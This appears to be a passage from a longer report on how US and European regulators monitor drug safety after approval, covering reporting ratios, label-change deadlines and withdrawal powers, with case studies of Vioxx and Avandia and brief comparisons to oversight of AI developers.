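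Congress has loosened the schedule for this search. In 2007 it required the FDA to screen the database every two weeks and to prepare a summary of the reports on each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used the drug, whichever came later. Congress dropped both requirements in 2016, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *New drugs*. The FDA must still screen regularly, and it must publish its best practices for monitoring. The summaries were harder to put off because they came due whether or not anyone was worried about the drug, though they may have added little to what regular screening had already caught.

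Once a signal is in the tracking system, a team of specialists evaluates it. They read the individual cases to see how soon the problem began, whether it went away when the patient stopped the drug and what else could explain it. They can also use health records and insurance claims, which include patients who took the drug without any trouble. If that isn't enough, the FDA can require the maker to run a new study.

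The FDA then closes the signal or acts on it. The agency's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists the possible actions: a label change, special safety measures for prescribing the drug, more research, and suspension or withdrawal from the market.

### A reporting ratio of 10

Analysts can't read millions of reports looking for patterns, so they use statistics to decide where to look first. A common measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of reports about one drug that mention an event with the same share for all other drugs.

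Say the database contains these reports:

| | Reports naming liver failure | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 20 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 500,000 |

Liver failure appears in 2% of the reports on the new drug and in 0.2% of the reports on other drugs. The PRR is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 500,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10

If the new drug's reports resembled everyone else's, about two of the 1,000 would name liver failure. The analysts have 20.

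Researchers usually call a result like this a signal if it meets a few conditions. The ones in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a study of serious skin reactions, are typical:

- at least three reports of the event for the drug
- a PRR of at least 2
- a chi-squared value of at least 4, which means that chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference
- a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely above 1

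The liver example passes easily, with a chi-squared value of about 159 and a confidence interval of roughly 6.5 to 15.5. The minimum of three reports is needed because very small counts can produce very large ratios. If a drug had only ten reports and two named liver failure, its PRR would be 100, but two reports are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The PRR is calculated from reports alone and leaves out how many people took the drug, so a PRR of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. Twenty cases among 10,000 patients would be alarming, while twenty among two million might be fewer than doctors would expect without the drug. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of European reports, gives this missing total as the reason such analyses cannot estimate the real risk or establish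 a cause.

The PRR can also change when the drug's risk has not. If patients send in another 1,000 reports about a harmless rash from the same drug, liver failure now makes up 20 of 2,000 reports, and the PRR falls from 10 to 5. News coverage can raise the PRR by prompting doctors to report liver problems they would otherwise have ignored.

The patients may be unusual, too. If doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with liver disease, reports on it will often name liver failure, whether or not the drug causes it. Analysts can reduce this problem by choosing a fairer comparison. *Pharmacovigilance of Androgen Receptor Pathway Inhibitors in Prostate Cancer*, for example, compared each drug only with reports on patients of similar age, sex and disease. But such adjustments can't remove every difference between patients. And when analysts test thousands of combinations of drugs and events,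 some will pass the statistical test by chance.

A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 10 justifies opening an investigation but doesn't settle it. A low ratio doesn't prove that a drug is safe, either. If heart attacks make up 2% of reports on other drugs and 3% of reports on a new one, the PRR is only 1.5, which is below the usual cutoff. Yet a 50% increase in heart attacks could harm far more people than a tenfold increase in a very rare liver disease. This problem matters for drugs like Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks in patients who were often already at risk because of their age.

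### Evidence for a warning, a box and a withdrawal

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a drug's label must warn of a significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if nobody has definitely established that the drug causes the harm. Our hypothetical PRR of 10 would probably not be enough by itself. Reports that several patients recovered after stopping the drug and fell ill again after restarting it would be much more persuasive.

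This standard lies between the rule-out and rule-in standards that AI developers use. An unresolved doubt is not enough for a warning, but the FDA and the maker don't have to wait for proof.

A contraindication, which tells doctors that certain patients should not take the drug, requires stronger evidence. The label may list only known hazards as contraindications, not theoretical possibilities. That makes sense because a mistaken contraindication could deprive patients of a drug they need.

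A boxed warning depends on the severity of the harm as well as the strength of the evidence. The evidence ordinarily has to include data from human patients, but severe harm in animals can be enough when no such data exist. The UConn School of Pharmacy notes that the FDA's drug center usually consults an advisory committee of outside experts before imposing a boxed warning.

Removing a boxed warning should arguably be harder than adding one. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described two cases in which researchers found that the FDA had needed more evidence to remove a boxed warning than to impose it. The researchers thought this was right. The agency has to act quickly when a danger appears, and it would lose credibility if it kept changing its mind. But a mistaken warning can stay on a drug for years and discourage doctors from prescribing it, an issue that later arose with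 the diabetes drug Avandia.

The government must make a formal finding and offer the maker a hearing before it can withdraw a drug's approval against the maker's wishes. The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), the main US drug law, includes two safety findings. One is that experience or tests show the drug to be unsafe. The other is that the drug "is not shown to be safe" for its approved use when new evidence is considered together with the old.

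For the second finding, the government has to show that the original case for the drug's safety no longer holds up, but it doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. This puts much of the burden of uncertainty on the maker, which accepted a similar burden when it applied for approval and had to provide evidence of safety before it could sell the drug. The finding is the closest thing in drug law to a rule-out standard, and it applies to the most drastic action available.

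Patients may continue taking the drug while a hearing is under way. In an emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA, can suspend approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary must find an "imminent hazard to the public health" and can't delegate that decision, so the FDA commissioner can't suspend a drug this way.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, the government can declare an imminent hazard at any point in a chain of events that may end in harm, even before anyone is injured. To judge the danger, the FDA commissioner considers how many people the product is likely to injure and how badly. Most of SB 53's definition of an incident, by contrast, requires actual harm.

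The FDA can also avoid a formal hearing by asking the maker to waive its right to one and take the drug off the market voluntarily. If the maker agrees, the agency withdraws the approval and publishes a short summary of both sides' reasons, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. This can be much faster than a hearing, but the maker can refuse. In 2025, the maker of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle disease, at first refused an FDA request to stop shipping it.

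### Who can change the label first

A drug's maker can often act before the regulator does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* lets it add or strengthen a warning and start using the new label as soon as the FDA receives its application for the change. The FDA reviews the wording afterwards, so a company that learns of a danger can't easily blame a slow regulator for its failure to warn users.

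The Highlights, a summary at the start of the label, are an exception. The maker needs approval before it changes them, and they must summarize any boxed warning. In practice, the maker can add an ordinary warning elsewhere in the label by itself, but it needs the FDA's agreement to put the most serious warnings in a box.

In a final rule, the FDA (2008) confirmed that a company could use this route to add a warning only if it had newly acquired information and sufficient evidence that the drug caused the harm. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had objected in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* that companies would use the causal standard as an excuse to delay warnings, and that the FDA had no reason to apply the same test to warnings a company must add and warnings it may add.

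Public Citizen had a good point about the test, because if the two standards are the same, a company with weaker but worrying evidence has to ask the FDA before it can warn doctors through the label. But labels are already long, and doctors may stop reading warnings if companies add one for every suspicion, perhaps mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits. A lower standard for voluntary warnings would be safer only if doctors could still find the important ones.

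The FDA can also take the first step itself. It must publish a quarterly list of the potential signals it has found in its database, and it doesn't need the maker's permission to name the drug. A listing means the agency is evaluating a possible risk, not that it has found one, and the FDA warns patients not to treat it as advice to stop taking the drug. The entry stays on the list until the FDA finishes its evaluation and either takes action or decides none is necessary.

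The list covers only signals from the report database, so it may miss a danger that first appears in a company's clinical trial. Still, outsiders can see which drugs have an open safety question and, eventually, what the FDA decided. Nobody publishes an equivalent list for AI models whose tiers are under review.

### The 2007 deadlines for a label change

Before 2007, the FDA had little power to force a label change. It usually negotiated the wording with the drug's maker, and the talks often dragged on. If they failed, the agency could threaten to withdraw approval because the label was misleading, but that was a drastic response to a dispute over wording, especially if the drug helped many patients.

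Congress then gave the FDA the power to order a label change, in section 505(o)(4) of the drug law. The agency first sends the maker a letter that describes the new safety information and proposes wording for the label. The maker must either apply to change the label or submit a rebuttal explaining why it thinks no change is necessary. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guide for drug companies, sets out the steps that follow if the two sides disagree. The deadlines in this process are counted in calendar days.

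| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The maker proposes a label change or sends a rebuttal | 30 days after the FDA's letter |
| The FDA and the maker discuss their disagreement | Up to 30 days after the FDA receives the response, unless it grants an extension |
| The FDA can order a change | Within 15 days after the discussions end |
| The maker can appeal against the order | Within 5 days of receiving it |
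| The maker submits the change the FDA ordered | Within 15 days of the order, or of the decision that ends the appeal |

The maker must submit the new label within 90 days of the first letter, unless there is an extension or an appeal. If the maker ignores the letter, it loses its chance to discuss the wording, and the FDA can issue an order after 30 days. If the maker accepts the FDA's wording without changes, the agency aims to approve the label within 45 days.

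A company that disobeys an order can be fined up to $250,000 per violation, with a limit of $1 million in a single proceeding, which a large drug company could easily afford. But the company would also be breaking the law by shipping the drug, and the government could seize supplies or ask a court to stop sales, which is a far more serious threat than the fine.

As the FDA expects, orders are rare. Its *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists about 70 from the drug center since 2008, only four of them since the start of 2020. Many concern old generic drugs, whose makers can receive an order directly when the original brand is no longer on sale. A few went to large companies, including one to Eli Lilly in 2021 over the antidepressant Prozac.

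The low number could mean that makers agree to change their labels because of the threat of an order. It could also mean that the FDA softens its demands to avoid a dispute. Outsiders can't easily tell which. The agency publishes its orders but treats a first letter about a single product as confidential, so outsiders can compare the old and new labels without knowing what the FDA originally asked for.

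The deadlines begin only after the FDA has decided that the label should change. The law requires the agency to notify the maker "promptly" after that decision but sets no deadline for the decision itself, so the FDA could spend years evaluating a signal and still complete the label change on time. It can also extend the discussions, for example to consult an advisory committee or get agreement from senior staff, and the draft guide sets no maximum length for an extension.

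### The European safety committee

The European Union gives this work to a separate committee within the European Medicines Agency, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which generally meets every month. Its members include experts from the national regulators, independent scientists, and representatives of patients and health professionals.

National regulators and the agency's staff screen a shared European database for signals. Once they find that a signal deserves further analysis, the regulator responsible for the drug has 30 days to confirm it. PRAC then considers the confirmed signal at one of its meetings. It can ask the maker for more data, recommend a label change or start a wider review, and it publishes its recommendations.

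In urgent cases, EU law gives PRAC 60 days to make a scientific recommendation. A second body then has 30 days to adopt a position. For drugs approved across the EU, this is the committee that assesses new medicines, and for other drugs it is a group of national regulators. The European Commission makes the final decision on EU-wide approvals.

This is a stronger guarantee than the American 90 days because the European deadline covers the time experts spend deciding whether the drug is too dangerous. However, a short deadline can force them to decide with little evidence, and PRAC's ordinary reviews can take much longer.

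A single EU country can start an urgent review of a drug, for instance if it is considering suspending it. The other countries' regulators don't have to agree, so one cautious regulator can make the rest look at the evidence. The country can also suspend the drug within its own borders while it waits for the EU's decision.

### Missing reports and company data

All these procedures depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Regulators never hear about many side effects, because a patient doesn't connect the symptom with the drug or a busy doctor doesn't fill in the form. If doctors reported one case in ten, the 20 reports of liver failure in the earlier example would represent 200 patients.

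Underreporting distorts the PRR only if people underreport some reactions more than others. If only a tenth of all reactions to all drugs reach the database, the ratio is still 10. But a doctor is more likely to report sudden liver failure in a healthy young man than a heart attack in a 75-year-old smoker, even if a drug caused both. The database is therefore best for detecting rare and striking reactions, and much worse for detecting a moderate increase in a common disease.

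The regulator also relies heavily on the company whose product it is judging. That company has the most data and often the most expertise, but also the most to lose. It usually pays for the trials, learns the results first and collects many of the reports of side effects. When the FDA proposes a warning, the company may submit a rebuttal.

The FDA can move to withdraw a drug if its maker has repeatedly or deliberately failed to make required reports, if the maker has refused to let the agency see its records, or if the original application contained an untrue statement of an important fact. These powers give companies strong reasons to be honest, but the agency has to discover the problem before it can use them.

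Health records and insurance data let the FDA calculate, without asking the maker, how often patients fall ill. Academic researchers can also help if companies publish enough of their trial results, as happened with Avandia. Neither source fully replaces the maker's own data, particularly when a drug is new and few patients have taken it outside trials.

### Approving a drug and monitoring it

Even a regulator with no financial stake in a drug may find it hard to judge the drug fairly after approving it. A serious new danger can suggest that the regulator's staff missed something or accepted weak evidence. At the FDA, the Office of New Drugs handles approvals, and the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology monitors drugs on the market. But the monitoring staff don't have the final say on what happens to a drug that worries them.

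The FDA staff who approve drugs keep a large role in label changes. An internal procedure for ordering these changes came from the Office of New Drugs (FDA, 2019). A reasonable argument for this is that the staff who approved a drug know its trial results and benefits, and someone has to weigh those benefits against the new risk. A safety office that looked only at harm might restrict a drug that saves more people than it injures.

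This argument resembles the case for letting an AI developer reassess its own models. The people who made the original decision know the most about it, but they also have the most reason to think it was right. The FDA is still better placed than OpenAI to review its own decisions, because its staff don't profit from sales and it must follow published legal standards. The staff who approved a drug still have their reputations at stake, though, and a monitoring office that can only recommend action may fail to persuade them.

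Congress was concerned enough about this in 2007 to require a single report, due within two years, on how the FDA handled its safety office's recommendations. It removed the requirement from the law in 2016. Europe has a more lasting check. If the committee that assesses new medicines disagrees with PRAC about a safety review, it must explain its scientific reasons in writing.

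## Vioxx: five years from approval to withdrawal

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. By March 2000, its maker, Merck, knew that patients taking Vioxx in a large trial had suffered several times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older drug. The label did not warn of the risk until April 2002, and Merck kept selling Vioxx until September 30, 2004. By then about 80 million people had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004).

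Merck sold Vioxx as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen and ibuprofen. Those drugs block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, while Vioxx blocks mainly COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding. By one estimate, such complications killed 16,500 people a year in the United States.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

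Merck tested this advantage in a trial called VIGOR. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The Vioxx patients took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. They had about half as many serious stomach problems, 2.1 per 100 patient-years compared with 4.5. (One patient taking a drug for one year is a patient-year.)

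Of the Vioxx patients, 0.4% had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients. The paper presented this as a lower risk with naproxen, a fifth of the risk with Vioxx, rather than as a higher risk with Vioxx.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could tell from the trial alone whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck thought naproxen was preventing them. Moan (2005) explained why on behalf of the company's Norwegian branch in *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?"). Blood platelets need COX-1 to clump into clots. Naproxen, taken strictly twice a day, suppresses clumping almost completely, much like low-dose aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks. Vioxx doesn't suppress clumping. In earlier trials, Merck had also found no more heart trouble with Vioxx than with a placebo or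 with painkillers other than naproxen.

The opposing explanation also had a plausible mechanism. The body uses COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clots. A drug that blocks COX-2 but leaves COX-1 working could tip the balance toward clotting.

The naproxen explanation also required an enormous effect. In the complete VIGOR data, Vioxx patients had five times as many heart attacks. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four heart attacks out of five. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, later pooled 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen reduced the risk by only about 14%. If that is right, Vioxx still multiplied the risk by about four:

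5 × 0.86 = 4.3

The figure is very uncertain because only 24 VIGOR patients had heart attacks. In fairness to Merck, all but one of the naproxen studies came out in 2002 or later.

The naproxen explanation allowed a delay because only a long placebo-controlled trial could refute it. Until someone finished one, Merck could treat the VIGOR result as a finding about naproxen, another company's drug. In effect, Merck applied a rule-in standard to Vioxx.

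Under either explanation, patients who took Vioxx instead of naproxen had more heart attacks, so doctors didn't need to know which one was right. In VIGOR, the Vioxx group had 21 fewer of the most serious stomach events and 16 more heart attacks. A doctor treating someone with a weak heart would have wanted to see both numbers on the label.

### The label change of April 2002

Merck reported the VIGOR results to regulators in March 2000 and applied that June to add them to the label. In February 2001 the FDA took them to its Arthritis Advisory Committee, which thought doctors should hear about the heart attacks. The label first carried warnings about heart attacks and strokes 14 months later, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

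The FDA could not yet order a label change, so it spent much of that time negotiating with Merck. It had wanted the heart findings under "Warnings", but they ended up under "Precautions", a less prominent section.

Merck had little commercial reason to hurry. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) describes an aggressive marketing campaign that the company launched between August 2000 and August 2001, while the FDA was considering the VIGOR results. Merck was still defending Vioxx three weeks before withdrawing it. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* recounts that on September 7, 2004, the company faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them about the drug's safety for the heart.

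### The APPROVe trial and its safety board

APPROVe, the trial that ended the dispute, tested whether three years of Vioxx would keep bowel polyps from growing back. Merck began enrolling patients in February 2000. These patients did not need a daily painkiller, so half of them could take a placebo.

In a trial like this, the patients, their doctors and the staff who run it don't know who is taking the drug, so that their expectations can't distort the results. This also keeps them from seeing whether the drug is hurting people, so a small group of experts, mostly from outside the company, compares the groups while the trial is running. This data monitoring committee, or safety board, can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The company doesn't have to agree, but it would have great difficulty explaining to patients or a court why it had ignored a recommendation to stop.

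Many committees have a stopping rule, a statistical limit that the researchers set in advance. APPROVe's board had none and had to use its own judgment. This is hard because a board has to protect patients from harm without stopping so soon that it might not learn whether the harm was real. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, criticizes researchers for stopping an Alzheimer's prevention trial early without rigorous procedures, which left data that nobody could interpret reliably.

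*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports patient outcomes in the APPROVe trial. The Vioxx group took 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose.

| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Rate per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
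| Events in the first 18 months | 22 | 20 |
| Events in the second 18 months | 24 | 6 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The safety board and the trial's steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early. Merck learned of the results on September 23, 2004, and told the FDA on September 27 about the board's recommendation. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30.

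Merck acted quickly once it had this result, and no regulator forced it to. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said he believed the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label. The drug had earned $2.5 billion in 2003, and Merck's shares fell 27% on the day of the announcement, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

It is less clear how much credit Merck deserves for APPROVe itself. Topol wrote that the danger came to light "only by happenstance". Moan replied that Merck had always planned to use APPROVe and two other trials to compare the heart safety of Vioxx with that of a placebo, and Bresalier and colleagues also describe the heart monitoring as planned. Still, Merck designed the trial to study polyps and was enrolling patients before it announced the VIGOR results. It had not responded to VIGOR by starting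 a trial mainly to count heart attacks.

### When the evidence was sufficient

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni and colleagues argued that Merck should have acted several years earlier. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined risk each time. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. The risk of heart attack was 2.3 times as high with Vioxx as with the alternatives (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33), and later trials hardly changed this estimate.

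Merck said the analysis by Jüni and colleagues was "not comprehensive or new" and left out two important studies, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. The Swedish drug regulator, which had no commercial interest in Vioxx, also disagreed with the analysis. Moan quotes the regulator's conclusion that no controlled data before APPROVe had suggested that Vioxx differed from a placebo in heart attack risk, and that there had been no basis for withdrawing the drug earlier.

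The meta-analysis itself partly supports the Swedish objection. VIGOR supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. In the trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, the relative risk was 1.04, but the confidence interval, 0.34 to 3.12, was too wide to show whether Vioxx raised the risk. Jüni and colleagues point out that the difference between the comparison groups could easily have been chance, but with so few heart attacks, their test could also have missed a real difference.

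The evidence in 2000 therefore probably didn't prove that Vioxx caused heart attacks, but it arguably met the FDA's lower standard for a warning, which is reasonable evidence of a causal association. It was certainly strong enough to justify a trial designed to settle the question.

In 2009, Joseph Ross and colleagues re-examined Vioxx's risks using 30 placebo-controlled trials, some unpublished. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* reports that by December 2000, patients on Vioxx had 2.18 times the risk of dying or having a clotting event as patients on placebo. This early figure came from few events and was too high. It had fallen to 1.35 times by June 2001 and was 1.43 times by September 2004.

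Merck answered that it first saw a difference from placebo in APPROVe and withdrew the drug within a week, according to ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*. In a letter to The Irish Times, it added that the researchers were paid consultants to lawyers who were suing the company. That is relevant, but the lawsuits also made the data available, as Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* notes, and outsiders could not have done the analysis otherwise.

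Ordinary medical records might have established Vioxx's cardiovascular risk sooner than the APPROVe trial did. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British family doctors' records to compare patients' use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use in earlier months. With this method, a clear signal appeared two years after the drug's launch, while a comparison between these patients and other Vioxx users needed three years.

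The researchers knew which harm to look for, which makes any search easier. The records would not have given the first warning, because two years after the British launch was May 2001, more than a year after Merck had the VIGOR results. But researchers could have used them to test Merck's naproxen explanation more than three years before the withdrawal. The records also cast doubt on Merck's reassurance that the danger began only after 18 months, because the risk was already higher in patients who had taken Vioxx continuously for three to six months.

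### Missing heart attacks and financial ties

Merck paid for VIGOR, and two Merck employees were among the paper's authors. The published paper left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which would have raised that group's count from 17 to 20, compared with 4 in the other group. Three editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* disclosed in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the VIGOR authors had known about the missing cases more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

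Merck defended the paper by saying that it reported results up to a cutoff date set in advance. But the paper's rates imply that the authors counted stomach problems, where the results favored Vioxx, over roughly 2,700 patient-years in each group, about the whole trial. They counted heart attacks over only about 2,300.

The omission made the risk look smaller but didn't hide it, since 17 to 4 was already alarming. The FDA had also posted the three cases on its website in February 2001, so James Wright, a critic quoted by CMAJ, found the journal's late concern "somewhat surprising." The editors answered that until November 2005 they had believed the authors learned of the cases too late to include them.

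Merck had even more control over the paper on another Vioxx trial, ADVANTAGE, and that paper omitted some patients' deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial, then wrote the first draft and sent it to him, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

The safety boards had ties to Merck too. In late 1999, VIGOR's board saw that 79 Vioxx patients had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen, and let the trial continue. National Public Radio reported in 2006 that the board's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock, and that he became a paid consultant to the company. The board had a respectable scientific reason to continue, because stopping would have left unanswered whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, but a chair with no financial stake in Merck could have made that case more credibly.

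Marvin Konstam, one of the four voting members of APPROVe's board, had received consulting fees from Merck and had led a 2001 analysis that found no significant increase in risk with Vioxx compared with a placebo. A Merck employee also sat on the board, without a vote. The board still recommended stopping the trial, so such ties don't decide every case.

David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, had studied patient records and concluded that high doses of Vioxx sharply increased the risk of heart attacks. In November 2004, he testified at a Senate Finance Committee hearing, recorded in *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2004), that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions. The managers described the exchange as normal scientific review, which an outsider can't easily distinguish from pressure to change a finding.

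In February 2005 the FDA asked a panel of 32 experts about Vioxx and two similar drugs, Celebrex and Bextra. The panel narrowly supported allowing Vioxx back on the market. The New York Times then reported that ten members had ties to the drugs' makers, and that nine of those ten had voted for both Vioxx and Bextra.

| Should the drug be on the market? | All members | Without the ten who had ties |
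|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 17 yes, 15 no | 8 yes, 14 no |
| Bextra | 17 yes, 13 no | 8 yes, 12 no |

The ten may have voted sincerely, since experts who work with companies often know the drugs best and may have seen patients benefit from them. But their votes reversed the result for both drugs. Merck never brought Vioxx back. The FDA was free to ignore the panel, and *Getting It Right* recounts that the agency asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra despite the vote.

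### The powers Congress gave the FDA in 2007

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which let the FDA order label changes. It also let the agency require a new study or trial when a safety concern arose after approval. Until then, the FDA had usually had to ask companies. With this power, it could have told Merck in 2001 to compare Vioxx with a placebo in a trial designed to count heart attacks. The results would still have taken years, but the FDA would have decided what the trial tested and set its deadline.

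The act also required the FDA to build a system for monitoring the health records of 100 million patients by 2012, which would help it detect common harms like heart attacks. Companies had to register most trials and post their results in a public database, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results from outside researchers.

Congress limited how often the FDA could grant waivers for experts with financial conflicts to serve on its advisory panels. Congress removed that limit in 2012, after complaints that the agency was struggling to find qualified members.

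## Avandia: a warning forced by outsiders and later reversed

To settle a lawsuit by New York State over the antidepressant Paxil, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to post its drug trial results online, before Congress required this of the whole industry. In 2007 two researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used those results to find signs that patients taking GSK's diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone) had more heart attacks. The FDA added a boxed warning about the risk that year and severely restricted the drug in 2010. In 2013 it concluded the danger was probably much smaller than it had feared and lifted most of the restrictions.

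### What GSK and the FDA knew by August 2006

The FDA approved Avandia in May 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Many people with diabetes die of heart disease, and Avandia raised patients' weight and cholesterol, so the FDA's medical reviewer wanted a study of the drug's long-term effects on the heart as a condition of approval. The FDA and the company agreed instead on a trial called ADOPT, designed to measure blood sugar control, according to *FDA's Role in the Evaluation of Avandia's Safety* (2009), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's record of a June 2007 hearing. European regulators rejected the drug in October 1999, then approved it for narrower use in July 2000 and asked the company for a heart safety trial, later named RECORD.

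In September 2005 GSK pooled its own trials and found 29% more ischemic events, meaning heart attacks and other problems caused by poor blood flow to the heart, among patients on Avandia. According to *Rosiglitazone* (Cohen, 2010), this increase was not statistically significant. GSK told the FDA in October that there might be a risk. By May 2006 GSK had updated its estimate to 31%, based on 42 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 70%. It sent this analysis to the FDA in August.

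GSK also sent a study of insurance claims from 33,363 patients, which found almost no difference in risk. Patients on Avandia had 1.75 hospital stays for heart attacks or blocked arteries per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.76 for patients on other diabetes drugs. Andrew von Eschenbach, then the FDA's commissioner, told the House committee that the agency had not discussed the data in public because the two results conflicted and it had started its own re-analysis. He also worried that frightened patients would stop treating their diabetes.

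Those were good reasons to keep analyzing the data, but they did less to justify saying nothing in the meantime. European regulators had the same data and added the pooled result to the European label soon afterwards. The American label had mentioned a possible increase in heart attacks since April 2006, but only because of one trial in patients who already had heart failure.

### A meta-analysis from public data

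New York had accused GSK of failing to disclose that Paxil might make teenagers more likely to attempt suicide. The June 2004 settlement required GSK to publish summaries of its clinical trials for all the drugs it sold, including Avandia, though nobody involved seems to have had Avandia in mind.

Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, combined 42 of the 116 trials they screened. They took 35 from GSK's website, including 26 that had never appeared in a journal. Another five came from documents the FDA had released when it considered approving the drug, and the last two were large, recently published trials, one of them ADOPT.

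| | Avandia | Other treatment or placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,560 | 12,283 |
| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 |
| Deaths from cardiovascular causes | 39 | 22 |

The combined totals from the trials are misleading because the trials differed in length and in how they divided patients between groups. The totals make Avandia look slightly safer, with a heart attack rate of 0.55% compared with 0.59% in the comparison group. But ADOPT followed its patients for about four years, while most of the other trials lasted a year or less, and it had twice as many patients on other drugs as on Avandia. It therefore added a lot of heart attacks to the comparison group's total.

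Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with Avandia (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of cardiovascular death were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74), an increase that could just barely be due to chance. The FDA had criticized GSK's own analysis for not keeping the trials separate in this way.

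The evidence was still limited because Nissen and Wolski had only summaries. They could not see when the heart attacks happened or how doctors had defined them, and they warned that reclassifying a few cases could change the result. They asked GSK to give its patient records to an independent academic center. Nissen disclosed research funding from several drug companies, including Takeda, which made Avandia's main rival, Actos (pioglitazone). He gave his consulting fees to charity.

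GSK saw the paper before the FDA did. *Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) recounts that a peer reviewer leaked the confidential manuscript to the company. Von Eschenbach said the FDA learned of the findings only when the journal published them on May 21, 2007. The agency issued a safety alert the same day.

The FDA says it was already planning to ask an advisory committee about Avandia, so the paper may have changed the timing more than the decision. But the agency had held a similar result from GSK for nine months without telling patients. It's hard to believe the FDA would have issued an alert that week if two outsiders hadn't published first.

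### The boxed warnings of 2007

In July 2007 the advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that Avandia increased the risk of ischemic events, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of Avandia's drug class. The committee also voted to keep Avandia on the market.

*The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA. What should we learn?* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) describes how the FDA's own staff disagreed about what to do. The safety monitoring office wanted Avandia off the market. It conceded that the risk was unproven but thought the possible harm was too serious to wait for proof. The Office of New Drugs, which had approved Avandia, wanted a stronger label and a new trial. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, kept the drug on sale.

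Avandia and Actos had both received a boxed warning about heart failure in August. In November GSK agreed to add the risk of heart attacks to Avandia's box, with a note that the evidence was "inconclusive", according to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Expands Black Box With Heart Attack Risk Information*. This came six months after the meta-analysis was published. The FDA and Merck had taken more than two years after the VIGOR results to agree on a less prominent warning for Vioxx. Avandia had been GSK's second-biggest drug, earning about $3 billion a year, and Cohen reports that sales halved once doctors knew about the possible danger.

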